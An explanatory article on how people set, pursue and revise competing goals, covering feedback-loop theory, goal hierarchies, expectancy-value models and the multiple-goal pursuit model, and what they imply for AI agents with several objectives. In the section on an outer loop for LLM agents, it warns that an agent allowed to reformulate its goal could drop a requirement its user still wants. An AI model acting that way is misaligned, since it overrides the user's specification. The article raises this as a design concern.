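# Human goal regulation as a model for AI agents with changing priorities

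## Goals, feedback loops and artificial objectives

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) defines self-regulation as the process by which people set, pursue and revise goals over time, in response to their own internal states and to outside feedback. It reserves the narrower term self-control for cases where two motives clash and one has to give way. A goal here is a represented state that a person acts to reach, keep or avoid, such as a finished thesis, a steady body weight or a quarrel with the neighbours. *Aiming at a Moving Target* (Gorges and Grund, 2017), a review of research on goal conflict, reports that people typically name between 10 and 15 goals when they list those they are currently striving for. They can't work on all of them at once, so they have to keep deciding which comes next, and the answer changes with deadlines, setbacks and moods.

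Artificial agents are programs that choose actions to pursue objectives. Like people, they often have several objectives that compete. Their designers usually decide in advance how much each objective counts by giving it a numerical weight. Some researchers would rather model agents on the way people manage competing goals, and evaluating that idea requires some terms from both psychology and AI.

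### The feedback loop

Many psychological models of goal pursuit start from the feedback loop, a cycle that senses the current state, compares it with the goal and acts to reduce the gap, or discrepancy, between them. *Principles of Feedback Control* (Carver and Scheier, 1998) divides the loop into four parts: an input function, a reference value, a comparator and an output function. For example, a driver who wants to hold a car at 50 km/h (reference value) reads 44 on the speedometer (input function), notices the discrepancy of 6 km/h (comparator) and presses the accelerator (output function). The driver keeps checking the speedometer, pressing harder on the way up a hill and easing off on the way down, so the speed hardly changes.

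The arithmetic of the simplest such loop explains that steadiness. Let r be the goal and p the sensed state, and suppose the action pushes on the state by k times the discrepancy, r − p. If a disturbance d, such as the hill, also pushes on the state, then p = k(r − p) + d, which gives p = (kr + d)/(1 + k). Only a fraction 1/(1 + k) of the disturbance affects the sensed state. Control engineers call k the gain, and in models of several goals the corresponding quantity is importance, the weight that multiplies a goal's discrepancy when goals compete.

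The control theorist William Powers built a general theory of behaviour on this contrast between varying actions and steady results. In *A Feedback Model for Behavior* (Powers, 1989) and a companion article that *Science* first printed in 1973, he rejected the behaviourist view that stimuli cause responses and purposes explain nothing. Powers argued that an organism acts to keep what it senses close to an internal reference, and that what experimenters call a stimulus is a disturbance that the organism cancels. "To behave is to control perception," he wrote, and he applied this claim to everything from spinal reflexes to self-actualization.

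It includes a test for identifying which quantity an organism controls. The experimenter guesses the quantity, pushes on it, and compares the effect with what physics alone would predict. Powers imagined a soldier at attention with one arm straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram should lift the arm by about 30 degrees. If the arm moves by only one degree, the muscles are cancelling nearly all of the push, and the guess that the soldier controls the arm's position looks right. The ratio of 30 degrees to one corresponds to a gain of 29 in the formula above.

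Powers also modelled data from rats that could avoid electric shocks by pressing a bar often enough. A feedback loop with a goal of zero shocks and two adjustable constants came within about one press per minute of the observed rates. The same constants worked equally well for a second rat, which had to press once per interval instead of eight times. Powers himself pointed out that this fit is less informative than it looks. In the model, a 1,400 percent change in a rat's sensitivity to shock altered its rate of pressing by only 37 percent, because a strong loop makes behaviour depend mainly on the apparatus and hardly at all on the animal. Several other mathematical forms fitted nearly as well. A feedback model can therefore predict what an organism does without showing how it works inside, which matters to anyone who hopes to copy those workings.

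Carver and Scheier brought the idea into the psychology of personality and social life. Their 1981 book argued that feedback processes underlie consciously controlled behaviour as well as the body's internal maintenance. Their chapter *Discrepancy-Reducing Feedback Processes in Behavior* credits this idea to a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, whose basic unit was a cycle of testing for a gap, operating on it, testing again and exiting once the gap had closed. Their 1998 chapter *Goals and Behavior* makes a broader claim, that for most practical purposes a reference value is a goal, and that life is a continual process of establishing goals and adjusting behaviour to match them. The 1981 book reported many experiments in detail. The 1998 book, which later authors often cite for the loop, contains less data and more speculation, as its preface acknowledges. It seems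 fairest to treat the general claim as a framework and to look for evidence in the specific models that grew out of it.

The framework is difficult to apply when progress toward a goal is hard to measure. Liberman and Dar (2009), in *Normal and Pathological Consequences of Encountering Difficulties in Monitoring Progress toward Goals*, observe that the cybernetic models were designed for fairly mechanical goals, such as grasping an object or regulating the temperature of a room. Someone who wants to be open-minded, or to impress an interviewer, may not know what success would look like, how far off it is, or whether extra effort is bringing it closer. Avoidance goals have a related problem, because the loop acts to widen a gap and has no definite stopping point. A person running from a snake knows what to get away from but not how far to run. People often cope by substituting something they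 can count. In one of Liberman and Dar's examples, a person who wants to be knowledgeable settles for reading at least two newspapers every day. A designer who has to write a numerical objective for an artificial agent makes the same kind of substitution, with the same risk that improving the count will not advance the real aim.

### Goals above and below other goals

Suppose the soldier now has to point at a passing helicopter. The arm still resists a brief push, so its position is still under control, yet over several seconds it moves upward and sideways as the helicopter approaches. Powers explained this with a second loop above the first. The higher loop senses the angle between the arm and the line of sight to the helicopter. Its output is the lower loop's goal, a target position for the arm, and it continually changes that goal to close the angle.

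Psychologists call the resulting structure a goal hierarchy. The level above a goal explains why a person pursues it, and the level below explains how. In an example from Liberman and Dar, a person wants to express support for a friend by calling them, and first needs the friend's number. Once they have the number, they turn their attention back to the call. If the number is missing, they move down another level, to finding the phone book. Carver and Scheier's hierarchy had nine levels, but three are enough for most everyday habits, according to *Theory Integration for Lifestyle Behavior Change in the Digital Age*, a paper on health behaviour. For walking, the three levels are improving one's health, walking 10,000 steps a day and taking a particular walk. A hierarchy lets a person's priorities change while their ultimate goal stays the same. Someone who sprains an ankle has to give up the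 walking goal but can still pursue the health goal in another way, such as swimming.

Powers thought the topmost human goals were inherited and tied to variables on which survival depends, though he would not rule out even self-actualization at that level. An engineered controller inherits no such goals. *Beyond reward prediction errors*, a paper on dopamine and movement, stresses that a living organism's reference value comes from within, whereas a user sets the temperature on a thermostat. Copying the human hierarchy into a machine would reproduce the way goals pass down from level to level, but somebody would still have to choose the goals at the top.

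In most goal hierarchies, some concrete goals serve several abstract goals, which a pyramid diagram does not show. Goal systems theory, set out in *A theory of goal-systems* (Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues, 2002), treats motivation as a form of cognition and focuses on the links between goals and means. In equifinality, several means serve one goal, as when someone can get fit by running, swimming or cycling. *Variety among Means* (Etkin, 2023) calls these means the equifinality set and notes that most goals have more than one means. In multifinality, one means serves several goals, as when cycling to work provides exercise, saves money and gets the cyclist to the office. Equifinality gives a person alternatives when one means is blocked, and a multifinal means can make it unnecessary to choose between goals.

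Neither pattern eliminates conflict. Gorges and Grund give the example of a person who wants to stay in touch with friends and could either go to Jane's party or help Tom move. Both serve the same goal but may compete for the same evening. Being a good friend and being successful at work need not conflict in the abstract, but conflicts arise at more concrete levels, where time, money and energy run short. Other conflicts would remain however much time was available, such as that of a manager who wants to be friends with the staff and also has to evaluate their performance.

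### Valence and expectancy

Psychological explanations of how people choose between competing goals rely mainly on two quantities, valence and expectancy. Valence is the value of working on a goal at a given moment, which can differ from the goal's lasting worth. A student may care far more about a degree than about clean laundry and still find the laundry more pressing on the evening before a trip. Expectancy is how likely the person believes they are to reach the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

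Expectancy-value theories combine value and expectancy, usually by multiplying them. Noba's *Motives and Goals*, a module of an online psychology textbook, defines commitment to a goal as the goal's value times the expectancy of achieving it. If a job application has a value of 8 and an expectancy of 0.5, and a short course has a value of 5 and an expectancy of 0.9, the products are 4 and 4.5, so commitment to the course is stronger even though the job is worth more. Multiplication also means that a hopeless goal produces no commitment, however valuable it is, which would not follow if people added the two quantities. The multiple-goal pursuit model (MGPM), a computational model of how people move between goals, similarly multiplies valence by expectancy and recalculates the product as the situation changes.

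### Several objectives in an artificial agent

The standard way to train an artificial agent by trial and error is reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually adjusts its behaviour so as to increase the total reward it can expect over time, with later rewards often counting for somewhat less. Everything the designer wants has to find its way into that number. Where there are two objectives, the designer can define a reward for each, r₁ and r₂, and combine them into a single score:

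r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

The numbers w₁ and w₂ are the objective weights. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which works with several separate rewards, has other ways of combining them, but the weighted sum is the simplest and is very common. In its basic form, the weights stay the same throughout training and use, so the exchange rate between the objectives is fixed. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, two units of the first objective are always worth three units of the second.

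A robot in a hospital storeroom might work ten hours a day. In an hour it can either deliver one order to a ward or restock one shelf, and there are always more orders waiting. The manager would like six deliveries and four restocked shelves a day, and so gives deliveries a weight of 0.6 and restocking a weight of 0.4. To maximize its score, the robot delivers for all ten hours, because an hour of delivery adds 0.6 and an hour of restocking only 0.4. Ten deliveries score 6.0, while the manager's preferred split scores 5.2. With the weights reversed, the robot only restocks. With equal weights every split scores the same, so no pair of weights makes six and four score higher than every other split.

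If the robot has two goals with targets, six deliveries and four shelves, and always works on the one with the larger discrepancy, it delivers for two hours, until four of each remain, and then alternates until both are done. If an accident empties three more shelves after four hours, when three of each remain, the discrepancies become three deliveries and six shelves. The robot then works on the shelves for three hours, goes back to alternating, and ends the day three tasks short, with the shortfall spread over both goals. Under the weighted sum, an hour of delivery would still be worth 0.6, so the accident would not change the robot's choices.

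This comparison somewhat understates what fixed weights can do. A competent designer could penalise the square of each discrepancy, so that large gaps count disproportionately more than small ones. A robot with equal, unchanging weights would then alternate in the same way. A better-shaped reward can produce much of what looks like changing priorities.

A change in what matters is harder to handle. Suppose a flood cuts off the hospital, and a late delivery could now kill a patient. The numbers of waiting orders and empty shelves are the same as the day before. Unless the designer foresaw such an event and included it in both the robot's observations and its reward, the robot keeps trading deliveries against tidy shelves at the old rate. Someone can retrain the robot with new weights, or train it from the start to accept weights as an input, but then something outside the robot has to choose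 the new weights. In a person, a higher-level goal, such as keeping patients safe, can make deliveries more important and tidy shelves less important within minutes.

The psychologist Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, proposed modeling agents on human self-regulation in the hope of making them safer and more adaptable. But people change priorities through several mechanisms, and an argument for copying one may not apply to another. The question is which of these mechanisms researchers have proposed for artificial agents, and what evidence supports copying them.

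## How feedback changes effort and targets for a single goal

The simplest of these mechanisms is a feedback loop with one goal, in which effort is proportional to the gap between the goal and current progress. Human effort is unlikely to be exactly proportional, but two predictions don't depend on that. People who check their progress should do better than people who don't, because people can't act on a gap they haven't noticed. People should also ease off once they reach the goal, because there is no gap left to close.

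### Whether checking progress helps

In a 1986 experiment, women on diets tasted chocolates and could eat as many as they needed to judge them. Some left their wrappers on the table, while others dropped them into a wastebasket that was already half full of wrappers. The women who could see their own wrappers ate fewer chocolates.

*Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (Harkin, Webb and colleagues, 2016) describes that experiment and pools the results of 138 others that, like it, randomly assigned people either to a programme that encouraged them to monitor their progress or to a control group. The 138 studies had 19,951 participants, and most concerned health goals such as losing weight or lowering blood pressure. On average, goal attainment was 0.40 standard deviations higher in the monitoring groups than in the control groups (d = 0.40, 95 percent confidence interval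 0.32 to 0.48). With a difference of that size, the average person in the monitoring group does better than about 66 percent of the control group.

The true effect may well be smaller. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and when Harkin and colleagues used a standard method to fill in 31 of them, the estimate fell to 0.19. They considered this too low, because the method can overcorrect when results vary this much. The 70 studies with reasonably large groups gave an estimate of 0.33, but better-designed studies tended to find smaller effects. A range of 0.2 to 0.4 seems reasonable.

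The effect depended heavily on what people monitored. Monitoring a behaviour, such as snacking, changed behaviour considerably (d = 0.79) but had no reliable effect on outcomes such as weight (0.14). Monitoring outcomes improved them (0.62) without reliably changing any particular behaviour (0.17). This is what one would expect of a feedback loop, which acts only on the quantity it senses. It also supports Liberman and Dar's worry about people who count newspapers to become knowledgeable.

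The basic loop explains two of the findings less well. Monitoring in public had a much larger effect (0.55) than monitoring in private (0.19), so part of the benefit may come from having an audience, which has no counterpart in the loop. Monitoring also sometimes backfires. In one trial that Harkin and colleagues cite, people who used a meter to track their exposure to ultraviolet light spent more time in the sun and got more sunburn. The meter may have reassured them, since feedback that shows no discrepancy removes the reason to act, whether or not the goal was sensible.

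Later, narrower reviews mostly agree. *Impact of feedback generation and presentation on self monitoring* examined randomised trials that combined self-monitoring with feedback, and found that physical activity programmes did better with feedback than without it (d = 0.29). *Effectiveness of interventions using self-monitoring to reduce sedentary behavior in adults* pooled 17 studies and found short-term benefits. But all of those programmes also used other techniques, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from monitoring.

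A comparator needs both a goal and a reading of the current state, so supplying both should work much better than supplying one. The psychologist Albert Bandura (1991), in *Social Cognitive Theory of Self-Regulation*, reports experiments that support this. People who had both a goal and feedback on their performance increased their effort substantially, while a goal alone or feedback alone had no lasting effect. However, *Key Elements of mHealth Interventions to Successfully Increase Physical Activity*, which compared 48 studies of programmes delivered through mobile devices, found that programmes with either behavioural goals or self-monitoring outperformed those with neither, but that having both added almost nothing (a difference of 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.29). One possible explanation is that some people who receive feedback set themselves goals without being asked, as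 Bandura also found. Someone with a step counter, for example, may decide to aim for 10,000 steps.

### Why people set themselves harder goals

Bandura attacked the prediction that people ease off when they reach a goal. He wrote that in a system that only reduces discrepancies, "matching a standard begets inertness", and human motivation doesn't work that way. For example, a runner who has finally covered ten kilometres in under 50 minutes often starts training for 48, which creates a new discrepancy. Bandura concluded that people alternate between creating discrepancies by adopting challenging standards and reducing them by working to meet those standards.

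He also argued that a feedback system could not prompt anyone to act until feedback had revealed a shortfall, whereas people raise their effort as soon as they adopt a goal. This second argument is weaker, because someone who has just decided to read 30 pages already knows that they have read none. Turning up a thermostat starts the heating at once for the same reason.

Control theorists answer the main objection with the goal hierarchy. The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver points out in *Response to Bandura* that nearly every theory of self-regulation, including Bandura's, has one. The runner may want to win a local race, and a time of 50 minutes won't be fast enough. Reaching the 50-minute goal then leaves a discrepancy at the higher level, and the higher loop reduces it by setting a harder target for the lower level, as in Powers's example of the soldier and the helicopter.

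This shows that feedback loops can produce harder goals, but not that they do so in people. If theorists can choose the higher goal after seeing the result, they can explain a raised, lowered or unchanged target, so the reply is testable only if someone identifies the higher goal in advance. Bandura accepted that a system controlling a feedback loop from above could keep raising or lowering the standard, which left the two sides disagreeing less about whether there is a loop than about what the system above it must do. He insisted that such a system would have to anticipate how much effort a goal needs, react emotionally to its own performance, judge its own capability and reflect on whether those judgements and standards were sound.

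### Raising and lowering the target

Goal revision means raising or lowering the target itself after feedback, and the two theories seem to predict opposite revisions. In *How (much) do people revise their goals after success and failure?*, Theobald, Lin and colleagues (2025) contrast the two. They read control theory as predicting that someone ahead of schedule can choose a less ambitious next step, while someone behind needs a more ambitious one. In Bandura's theory, success builds confidence and leads to a higher goal, while failure undermines confidence and leads to a lower one.

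Theobald and colleagues found 28 studies in which people could revise a goal for a specific task. People tended to raise their goals after success and lower them after failure, which favours Bandura's account. Larger gaps between goal and performance were associated with larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.51.

Whether this counts against control theory depends on the kind of task. Suppose a student has to summarise 70 pages in ten days and aims for seven pages a day. If she finishes ten on the first day, she can lower her daily goal to 6.7 for the remaining nine days. If she finishes only four, she has to raise it to 7.3. A student who aims to learn 30 French words a day has no total to complete, so she can try 35 if 30 is easy, or settle for 20 if she keeps stopping there. Most of the research has used tasks like learning vocabulary, where a shortfall today adds nothing to tomorrow's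 work. In an earlier study of tasks that did add up, some students raised their next goal after a failure in order to catch up. The 28 studies therefore show what people do when they don't have to make up a shortfall, and are weaker evidence about work with a fixed total and a deadline.

Donovan and Williams (2003), in *Missing the mark*, studied goal revision outside the laboratory by following 100 college track and field athletes through an eight-week competitive season. The athletes had goals for individual competitions and for the whole season, and they were more likely to lower both when they fell short by a large margin. How much they revised their goals also depended on how much of the season remained and whether they thought the cause of the result would last. A high jumper who blames a lack of talent has more reason to expect the same result next week than one who blames a wet runway.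 Theobald and colleagues add that athletes who had not yet reached their goal became more likely to lower it as the end of the season approached.

Donovan and Williams observed these shortfalls rather than creating them, so part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The shortfall is the old goal minus the performance, and the reduction is the old goal minus the new one, so an unusually high old goal makes both larger. An athlete who names an overambitious height one week and a more typical one the next will show a large shortfall followed by a large reduction, even if they learned nothing from the performance. The effects of time and perceived causes are harder to explain this way. They suggest that people respond to what a failure implies about their future chances as well as to its size.

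### Does confidence raise or lower effort?

Theobald and colleagues identify self-efficacy, a person's belief in their ability to perform a task, as the main link between a result and the goal that follows it. Self-efficacy contributes to a person's expectancy of reaching a goal. In Bandura's account, more self-efficacy is generally better because confident people set higher goals and try harder after a setback. But a feedback loop implies that confidence can also reduce effort. If a student's confidence makes them feel nearly ready for an exam, they perceive a small discrepancy between their preparation and their goal, and study less.

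People who believe in their ability tend to perform better, but this may be because good performance made them confident. Following the same people over time can help separate the two explanations. Vancouver, Thompson and Williams did this in *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance* (2001), using Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden pattern of colours from clues given after each guess. Among 56 undergraduates, greater confidence tended to precede worse performance by the same person. Yet in this line of research, according to Vancouver, a person's average confidence and average performance had a positive correlation of 0.54. His explanation for the worse performance is that players who feel capable also feel they have thought the clues through, and so stop thinking too early.

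Bandura and the goal-setting researcher Edwin Locke replied in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003) that nine meta-analyses contradicted the idea that belief in one's capabilities is harmful. That is a lot of evidence, but comparisons between people can't settle what happens when one person's confidence rises and falls. Bandura later criticised the experiments, arguing among other things that Mastermind is a guessing game in which nobody can build skill from one round to the next. Vancouver answered that the same method of finding the colours works in every round, and that players differed measurably in ability. He conceded that the results might not carry over to tasks in which each performance builds on the last.

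A later experiment by Vancouver and two colleagues, described in Beck and Schmidt's (2018) *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, helps to explain how both sides could be right. Participants had three minutes to "nail" as many boards as they could by clicking on squares that moved around a screen. Before each board appeared, they learned its size and chose how long to spend on it, from zero to ten seconds. They often skipped the smallest boards, which they doubted they could hit, but among the boards they attempted, they allowed more time for the smaller ones. Confidence therefore made people more likely to attempt a board but led them to allow less time for the boards they attempted. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of confidence, since smaller boards really do take longer to hit.

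Suppose a participant gives no time to a board with a 20 percent chance of success, nine seconds to one with a 50 percent chance and one second to one with an 80 percent chance. A researcher will find that confidence increases effort when comparing the first two boards, but reduces it when comparing the last two. A straight line fitted to all three will be almost flat.

Vancouver and Purl (2017), in *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance*, turned this reconciliation into a working model. They started from an existing model of how people choose goals, in which self-efficacy has a positive effect, and added a process with a negative effect that operates while a person pursues the goal. Together the two processes can produce positive, negative or null relationships between self-efficacy and performance. The model also reproduced the results of a 2010 experiment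 in which the effect of self-efficacy depended on how ambiguous the feedback was. Reproducing a published result is a weaker test than predicting a new one, but the model does make a specific claim about self-efficacy's effects at two stages, where the earlier dispute was over whether a single correlation was positive or negative.

Lower effort isn't necessarily a failure. Beck and Schmidt studied people taking a mathematics test and found that, when confident, they reduced their effort mainly if time was short. People then performed best overall by spending a moderate amount of time on each problem, because this left time for other problems. But overconfidence leads people to stop before they have done enough.

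### An outer loop for artificial agents

The nearest artificial counterpart to goal revision is Agent Cybernetics, a framework that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*. It uses the control theory of the 1940s and 1950s to derive design rules for agents built on large language models. In such an agent, the model chooses an action, such as editing a file, and reads the result before choosing the next, sometimes for thousands of steps.

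One of its six principles, on goals, borrows the idea of two feedback loops from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A fast inner loop keeps the system within an acceptable region, and a slow outer loop changes that region if the system keeps leaving it. In an agent, the inner loop keeps the current goal steady, which counters goal drift, the agent's gradual departure from its original task. The outer loop changes the goal when the inner loop's corrections keep failing.

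For an agent that writes software, Wang and colleagues specify that the surrounding program inserts a structured reminder every 20 to 50 steps into the text the model reads. The reminder contains the original specification, the finished items, the pending items and the requirements that the code currently violates. If the list of violated requirements does not shrink for m consecutive checkpoints, the outer loop reformulates the goal or refers the matter to a human. For a research agent, the inner loop measures how similar each new search is to the original question and flags searches that fall below a threshold. After m unsuccessful corrections, the agent may propose a revised question, but it must justify the change with evidence and get explicit confirmation before adopting it.

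A coding agent measures the discrepancy by running tests, so, unlike a person, it can't shrink the discrepancy by being overconfident about its progress. A research agent lacks this protection because evidence about a hypothesis arrives slowly and the agent has to interpret it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend more caution about revising goals where feedback is sparse.

The athletes also took account of why they had failed, whereas a count of m failed checkpoints is the same whether a requirement is impossible or the agent lacks the right tool. Changing the specification makes sense in the first case, but in the second the agent needs the tool. The athletes were revising their own goals, too, while a programming agent's specification belongs to its user. A design that permits either reformulation or referral to a human could therefore let the agent drop a requirement the user still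 wants.

The outer loop also responds only to persistent failure, so an agent that passes all its tests has no reason to attempt anything harder. Bandura thought this inertness disqualified feedback loops as an account of human motivation, but it may be exactly what the user of a programming tool wants.

None of this has experimental support yet. Wang and colleagues wrote a position paper that reports no experiments and leaves the value of m open. They observe that developers increasingly build something like the inner loop, but that outer-loop restructuring "remains largely unimplemented".

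## Choosing which goal to work on next

A student who has set a target for her French vocabulary still has to decide whether to spend the evening on French or on history. An hour of French leaves her as far from her history goal as before, with one less hour to reach it. The multiple-goal pursuit model (MGPM), which describes such choices, came from experiments with a single laboratory task.

### Scheduling for two colleges

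Participants in the task draw up class timetables for students at two fictitious colleges. They can work on only one college at a time, and new students keep joining both queues. With this task, Schmidt and DeShon found in *What to Do?* (2007) that people gave more time to whichever college was further from its goal, but that the effect of this gap changed as time ran out. Ballard, Vancouver and Neal, in *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines*, describe the change as a reversal, with people moving toward the college with fewer students waiting as the deadline approached.

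*Self-Regulation in Concurrent Multiple-Goal Contexts*, Schmidt's (2003) doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment with the same task. The participants were 252 undergraduates at Michigan State University. Each queue started with five students and gained 19 more over 30 minutes, and the two goals were to have each queue empty at the end. A valid timetable needed four classes on the same day with no overlaps, and had to meet a few other conditions. The computer recorded which college was on the screen each second. Every six minutes it paused for participants to rate how far they felt from each goal and predict how many students would remain in each queue. Schmidt made the task hard on purpose, and only 14 percent of participants emptied both queues.

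For each point on a seven-point scale by which one college seemed further behind than the other, participants spent about six percentage points more of the next six minutes on it. Incentives also had a large effect. Schmidt divided participants into six groups, which differed in whether emptying each queue earned a $10 gift certificate, let participants keep one they already held, or earned nothing. When only one queue carried an incentive, participants spent about 70 percent of their time on it. When they could win a certificate on one queue and lose one on the other, they spent 59 percent of their time on the queue where they could lose one.

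The evidence for the reversal is much weaker. In the last six minutes participants favoured the college with the shorter queue, but the effect was small and barely significant, and it came from an exploratory analysis. It also appeared only when Schmidt measured the gap by the number of students actually waiting. When he used the gap as participants perceived it, their preference for the more distant goal weakened over time but did not reverse. This fits poorly with feedback theories, in which people act on what they perceive. The early preference is better supported. *Quantifying the psychological value of goal achievement*, which summarises the wider literature, concludes that people generally allocate time and effort according to need.

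The reversal may also depend on incentives, judging by the completion rates. In the group with no incentives, 13 percent emptied the first queue, 15 percent the second and 13 percent both, so only about 2 percent finished exactly one. Among participants who could win a certificate on each queue, the figures were 42, 45 and 26 percent, so about 35 percent finished exactly one. People may be willing to sacrifice one goal for another only when reaching a goal brings something that getting close to it doesn't.

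### Why the preference might switch

The usual explanation is expectancy, a person's estimate of how likely they are to reach a goal. A long queue needs the most work when 25 minutes remain, but with five minutes left there may not be enough time to empty it.

Schmidt and Dolis (2009), in *Something's Got to Give*, found that people's perceived chance of meeting both goals altered the link between relative progress and the time they gave each task. According to Ballard and colleagues' summary, people often favoured the goal they were further from reaching when they expected to meet both, and the nearer goal when they expected to miss at least one. Harder pairs of goals did not change total output across the two tasks, but they did influence how people divided their effort. Schmidt and Dolis suggest that people facing two difficult goals may partly or totally abandon one to make sure they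 meet the other.

The effect of confidence changed in a similar way during Schmidt's experiment. Early in the session, participants favoured the college they were less confident about, and later the one they were more confident about.

Neither finding proves that falling expectancy causes the switch. Schmidt and Dolis describe expectancy as a moderator, meaning that the effect of a gap depends on what people expect. Ballard and colleagues describe it as a mediator, meaning that the approaching deadline lowers expectancy, which then produces the switch. The causal version is plausible, but someone who has already decided to drop a goal would also report little hope of reaching it. *A Matter of Time* (Schmidt, Dolis and Tolli, 2009) found that the effect of relative progress depended jointly on time and on how volatile the environment was.

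### How the model works

Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt turned the expectancy explanation into a working model in *A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit* (2010). They built it from four kinds of small feedback loop, which they call agents, though each does little more than compare two quantities.

The task agent compares performance with the goal, which gives the discrepancy d. For a queue of 12 students and a goal of zero, d is 12. Multiplying the discrepancy by the goal's importance gives its valence:

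V = importance × d

Multiplying the same discrepancy by the time the person expects each unit to take gives the time required:

TR = d × expected time per unit

The time agent compares the clock with the deadline to calculate the time available, TA. The expectancy agent compares TA with TR to produce the expectancy, E. The choice agent compares V × E across the goals and selects the goal with the highest product to work on. The work reduces that goal's discrepancy, time passes, and the calculation repeats with the new values.

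A large discrepancy thus makes work on a goal more valuable and success less likely. While there is plenty of time, people expect to reach both goals, so valence determines which one they work on. As the deadline approaches, expectancy falls more for a long queue than for a short one, and it starts to determine the choice. In simulations, the 2010 model reproduced Schmidt and DeShon's results, including the reversal, and varying its parameters accounted for differences between participants. Its builders already knew those results, so the match shows that the mechanism could produce the behaviour but doesn't establish that people use it.

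The 2010 version calculated expectancy as TA minus TR, with a floor of zero. Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2016), in *An Integrative Formal Model of Motivation and Decision Making*, revised this and several other parts of the model. Their objection was that subtraction leaves no hope at all to a person who has exactly as much time as they need, when most people would put their chances at about even. They replaced it with an S-shaped curve:

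E = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(TA − TR)))

If TA equals TR, expectancy (E) is 0.5 for any time sensitivity (γ). When γ is 0.5, expectancy is 0.95 with six hours to spare and 0.05 with six hours too few. A larger γ makes the curve steeper, so a small change in spare time moves a person from high expectancy to low.

### A worked example

Suppose a writer has 30 hours left to finish two reports. Report A is 24 pages short and report B is 12 pages short. Each page takes an hour, both reports have an importance of 1, γ is 0.5, and ties go to A. The example uses the 2010 choice rule and the 2016 expectancy curve.

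At the start, A needs 24 of the 30 hours, which leaves 6 to spare. Its expectancy is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × 6)) = 0.953, and its product is 24 × 0.953 = 22.9. B has 18 hours to spare, so its expectancy is almost 1 and its product is 12.0. The writer therefore works on A. The table shows the calculation at the points where something changes.

| Hours worked | Hours left | Pages left, A | Pages left, B | V × E for A | V × E for B | Next hour goes to |
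|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 24 | 12 | 22.9 | 12.0 | A |
| 12 | 18 | 12 | 12 | 11.4 | 11.4 | A (tie) |
| 13 | 17 | 11 | 12 | 10.5 | 11.1 | B |
| 19 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6.54 | 6.58 | B |
| 20 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 5.85 | 5.85 | A (tie) |
| 21 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 5.12 | 4.98 | A |
| 28 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.38 | B |

The writer spends the first 12 hours on A, which brings the reports level, and then alternates between them for eight hours, four on each. The pattern breaks at hour 21, when the writer chooses A. B has one more page left than A, which in earlier rounds was enough for the writer to work on B next, but B's expectancy has now fallen to 0.62, against 0.73 for A, and the extra page no longer makes up for the difference.

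From then on, working on A widens the gap. Each hour spent on A reduces both the time available and the time A requires, so A's expectancy stays at 0.73. B still requires eight hours but has less time available, so its expectancy keeps falling. The writer finishes A at hour 28, spends the last two hours on B and leaves it six pages short.

The two reports need 36 hours in total, so about six pages will be missing however the writer divides the time. The rule affects which report those pages are missing from. If the writer always worked on the report with the larger discrepancy, they would keep alternating until the end, and both reports would be three pages short.

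The same thing happens under the full rule if γ is 0.1 instead of 0.5. Expectancy then changes so gradually that it never outweighs the extra page, and the writer misses both deadlines. If γ is 0.5 but the importance of B is doubled, the writer finishes B after 15 hours and leaves A six pages short.

The rule is based only on the next hour, so it doesn't reveal at the start that 36 hours of work won't fit into 30. A writer who follows it works for six hours on a report and never finishes it. *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals* finds that people also depart systematically from the best possible choices.

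### Uncertain outcomes and avoidance goals

In the worked example, an hour of writing always produces a page. The 2016 revision, known as MGPM*, also covers actions whose results are uncertain. It draws on decision field theory, a model from 1993, and replaces the single comparison of products with preferences that rise and fall over time as the person considers possible outcomes. The person acts once the preference for one action crosses a threshold.

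The revision also covers avoidance goals, such as keeping two machines from overheating. An avoidance goal is urgent when the discrepancy is small, because the unwanted outcome is close.

Ballard, Yeo and colleagues used simulations to generate predictions and then tested them in an experiment, which is a more demanding test of a model than fitting known results. Among participants with two approach goals, those with low time sensitivity favoured the goal with the larger discrepancy, and those with high time sensitivity favoured the one with the smaller discrepancy. Participants with two avoidance goals generally favoured the smaller discrepancy. Those with one goal of each kind shifted from the approach goal to the avoidance goal as time passed. All these effects weakened with increasing risk, as the model predicted. The model also explained the data better than the 2010 version did.

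The result for time sensitivity matters most for anyone who wants to copy the rule. Two people with the same goals, progress and deadline can have opposite priorities, and in the model this difference comes from one constant, their time sensitivity.

### Where the estimates and the importance come from

The 2010 model treats the expected time per unit as given, but in practice people find out how fast they are by working. *Change one can believe in* (Vancouver, Weinhardt and Vigo, 2014) added learning to the model to explain how people form beliefs about their rate of progress and about uncertainty in their surroundings. It used the same feedback structure for learning as for the choice of goals.

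Such beliefs can change which goal the writer should work on first. If the writer discovers at the outset that a page takes 90 minutes, report A will take 36 hours instead of 24. With 30 hours left, its expectancy drops from 0.95 to 0.05 and its product from 22.9 to 1.1. Report B will now take 18 hours, but its product is still 12.0, so the writer should start with B.

Vancouver and colleagues checked the extended model against two studies, one of them Schmidt and DeShon's. The model accounted for findings in both that earlier theories of self-regulation could not explain. But like the 2010 simulations, this check used results that had already been published.

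Importance is also a given in the 2010 model. This is a larger gap, because a person's values enter the calculation through importance. *Derivation of Gain in a Hierarchical Multiple-Goal Pursuit Model* (2017) proposes deriving a goal's importance from the importance of the higher goals it serves and the strength of its links to them.

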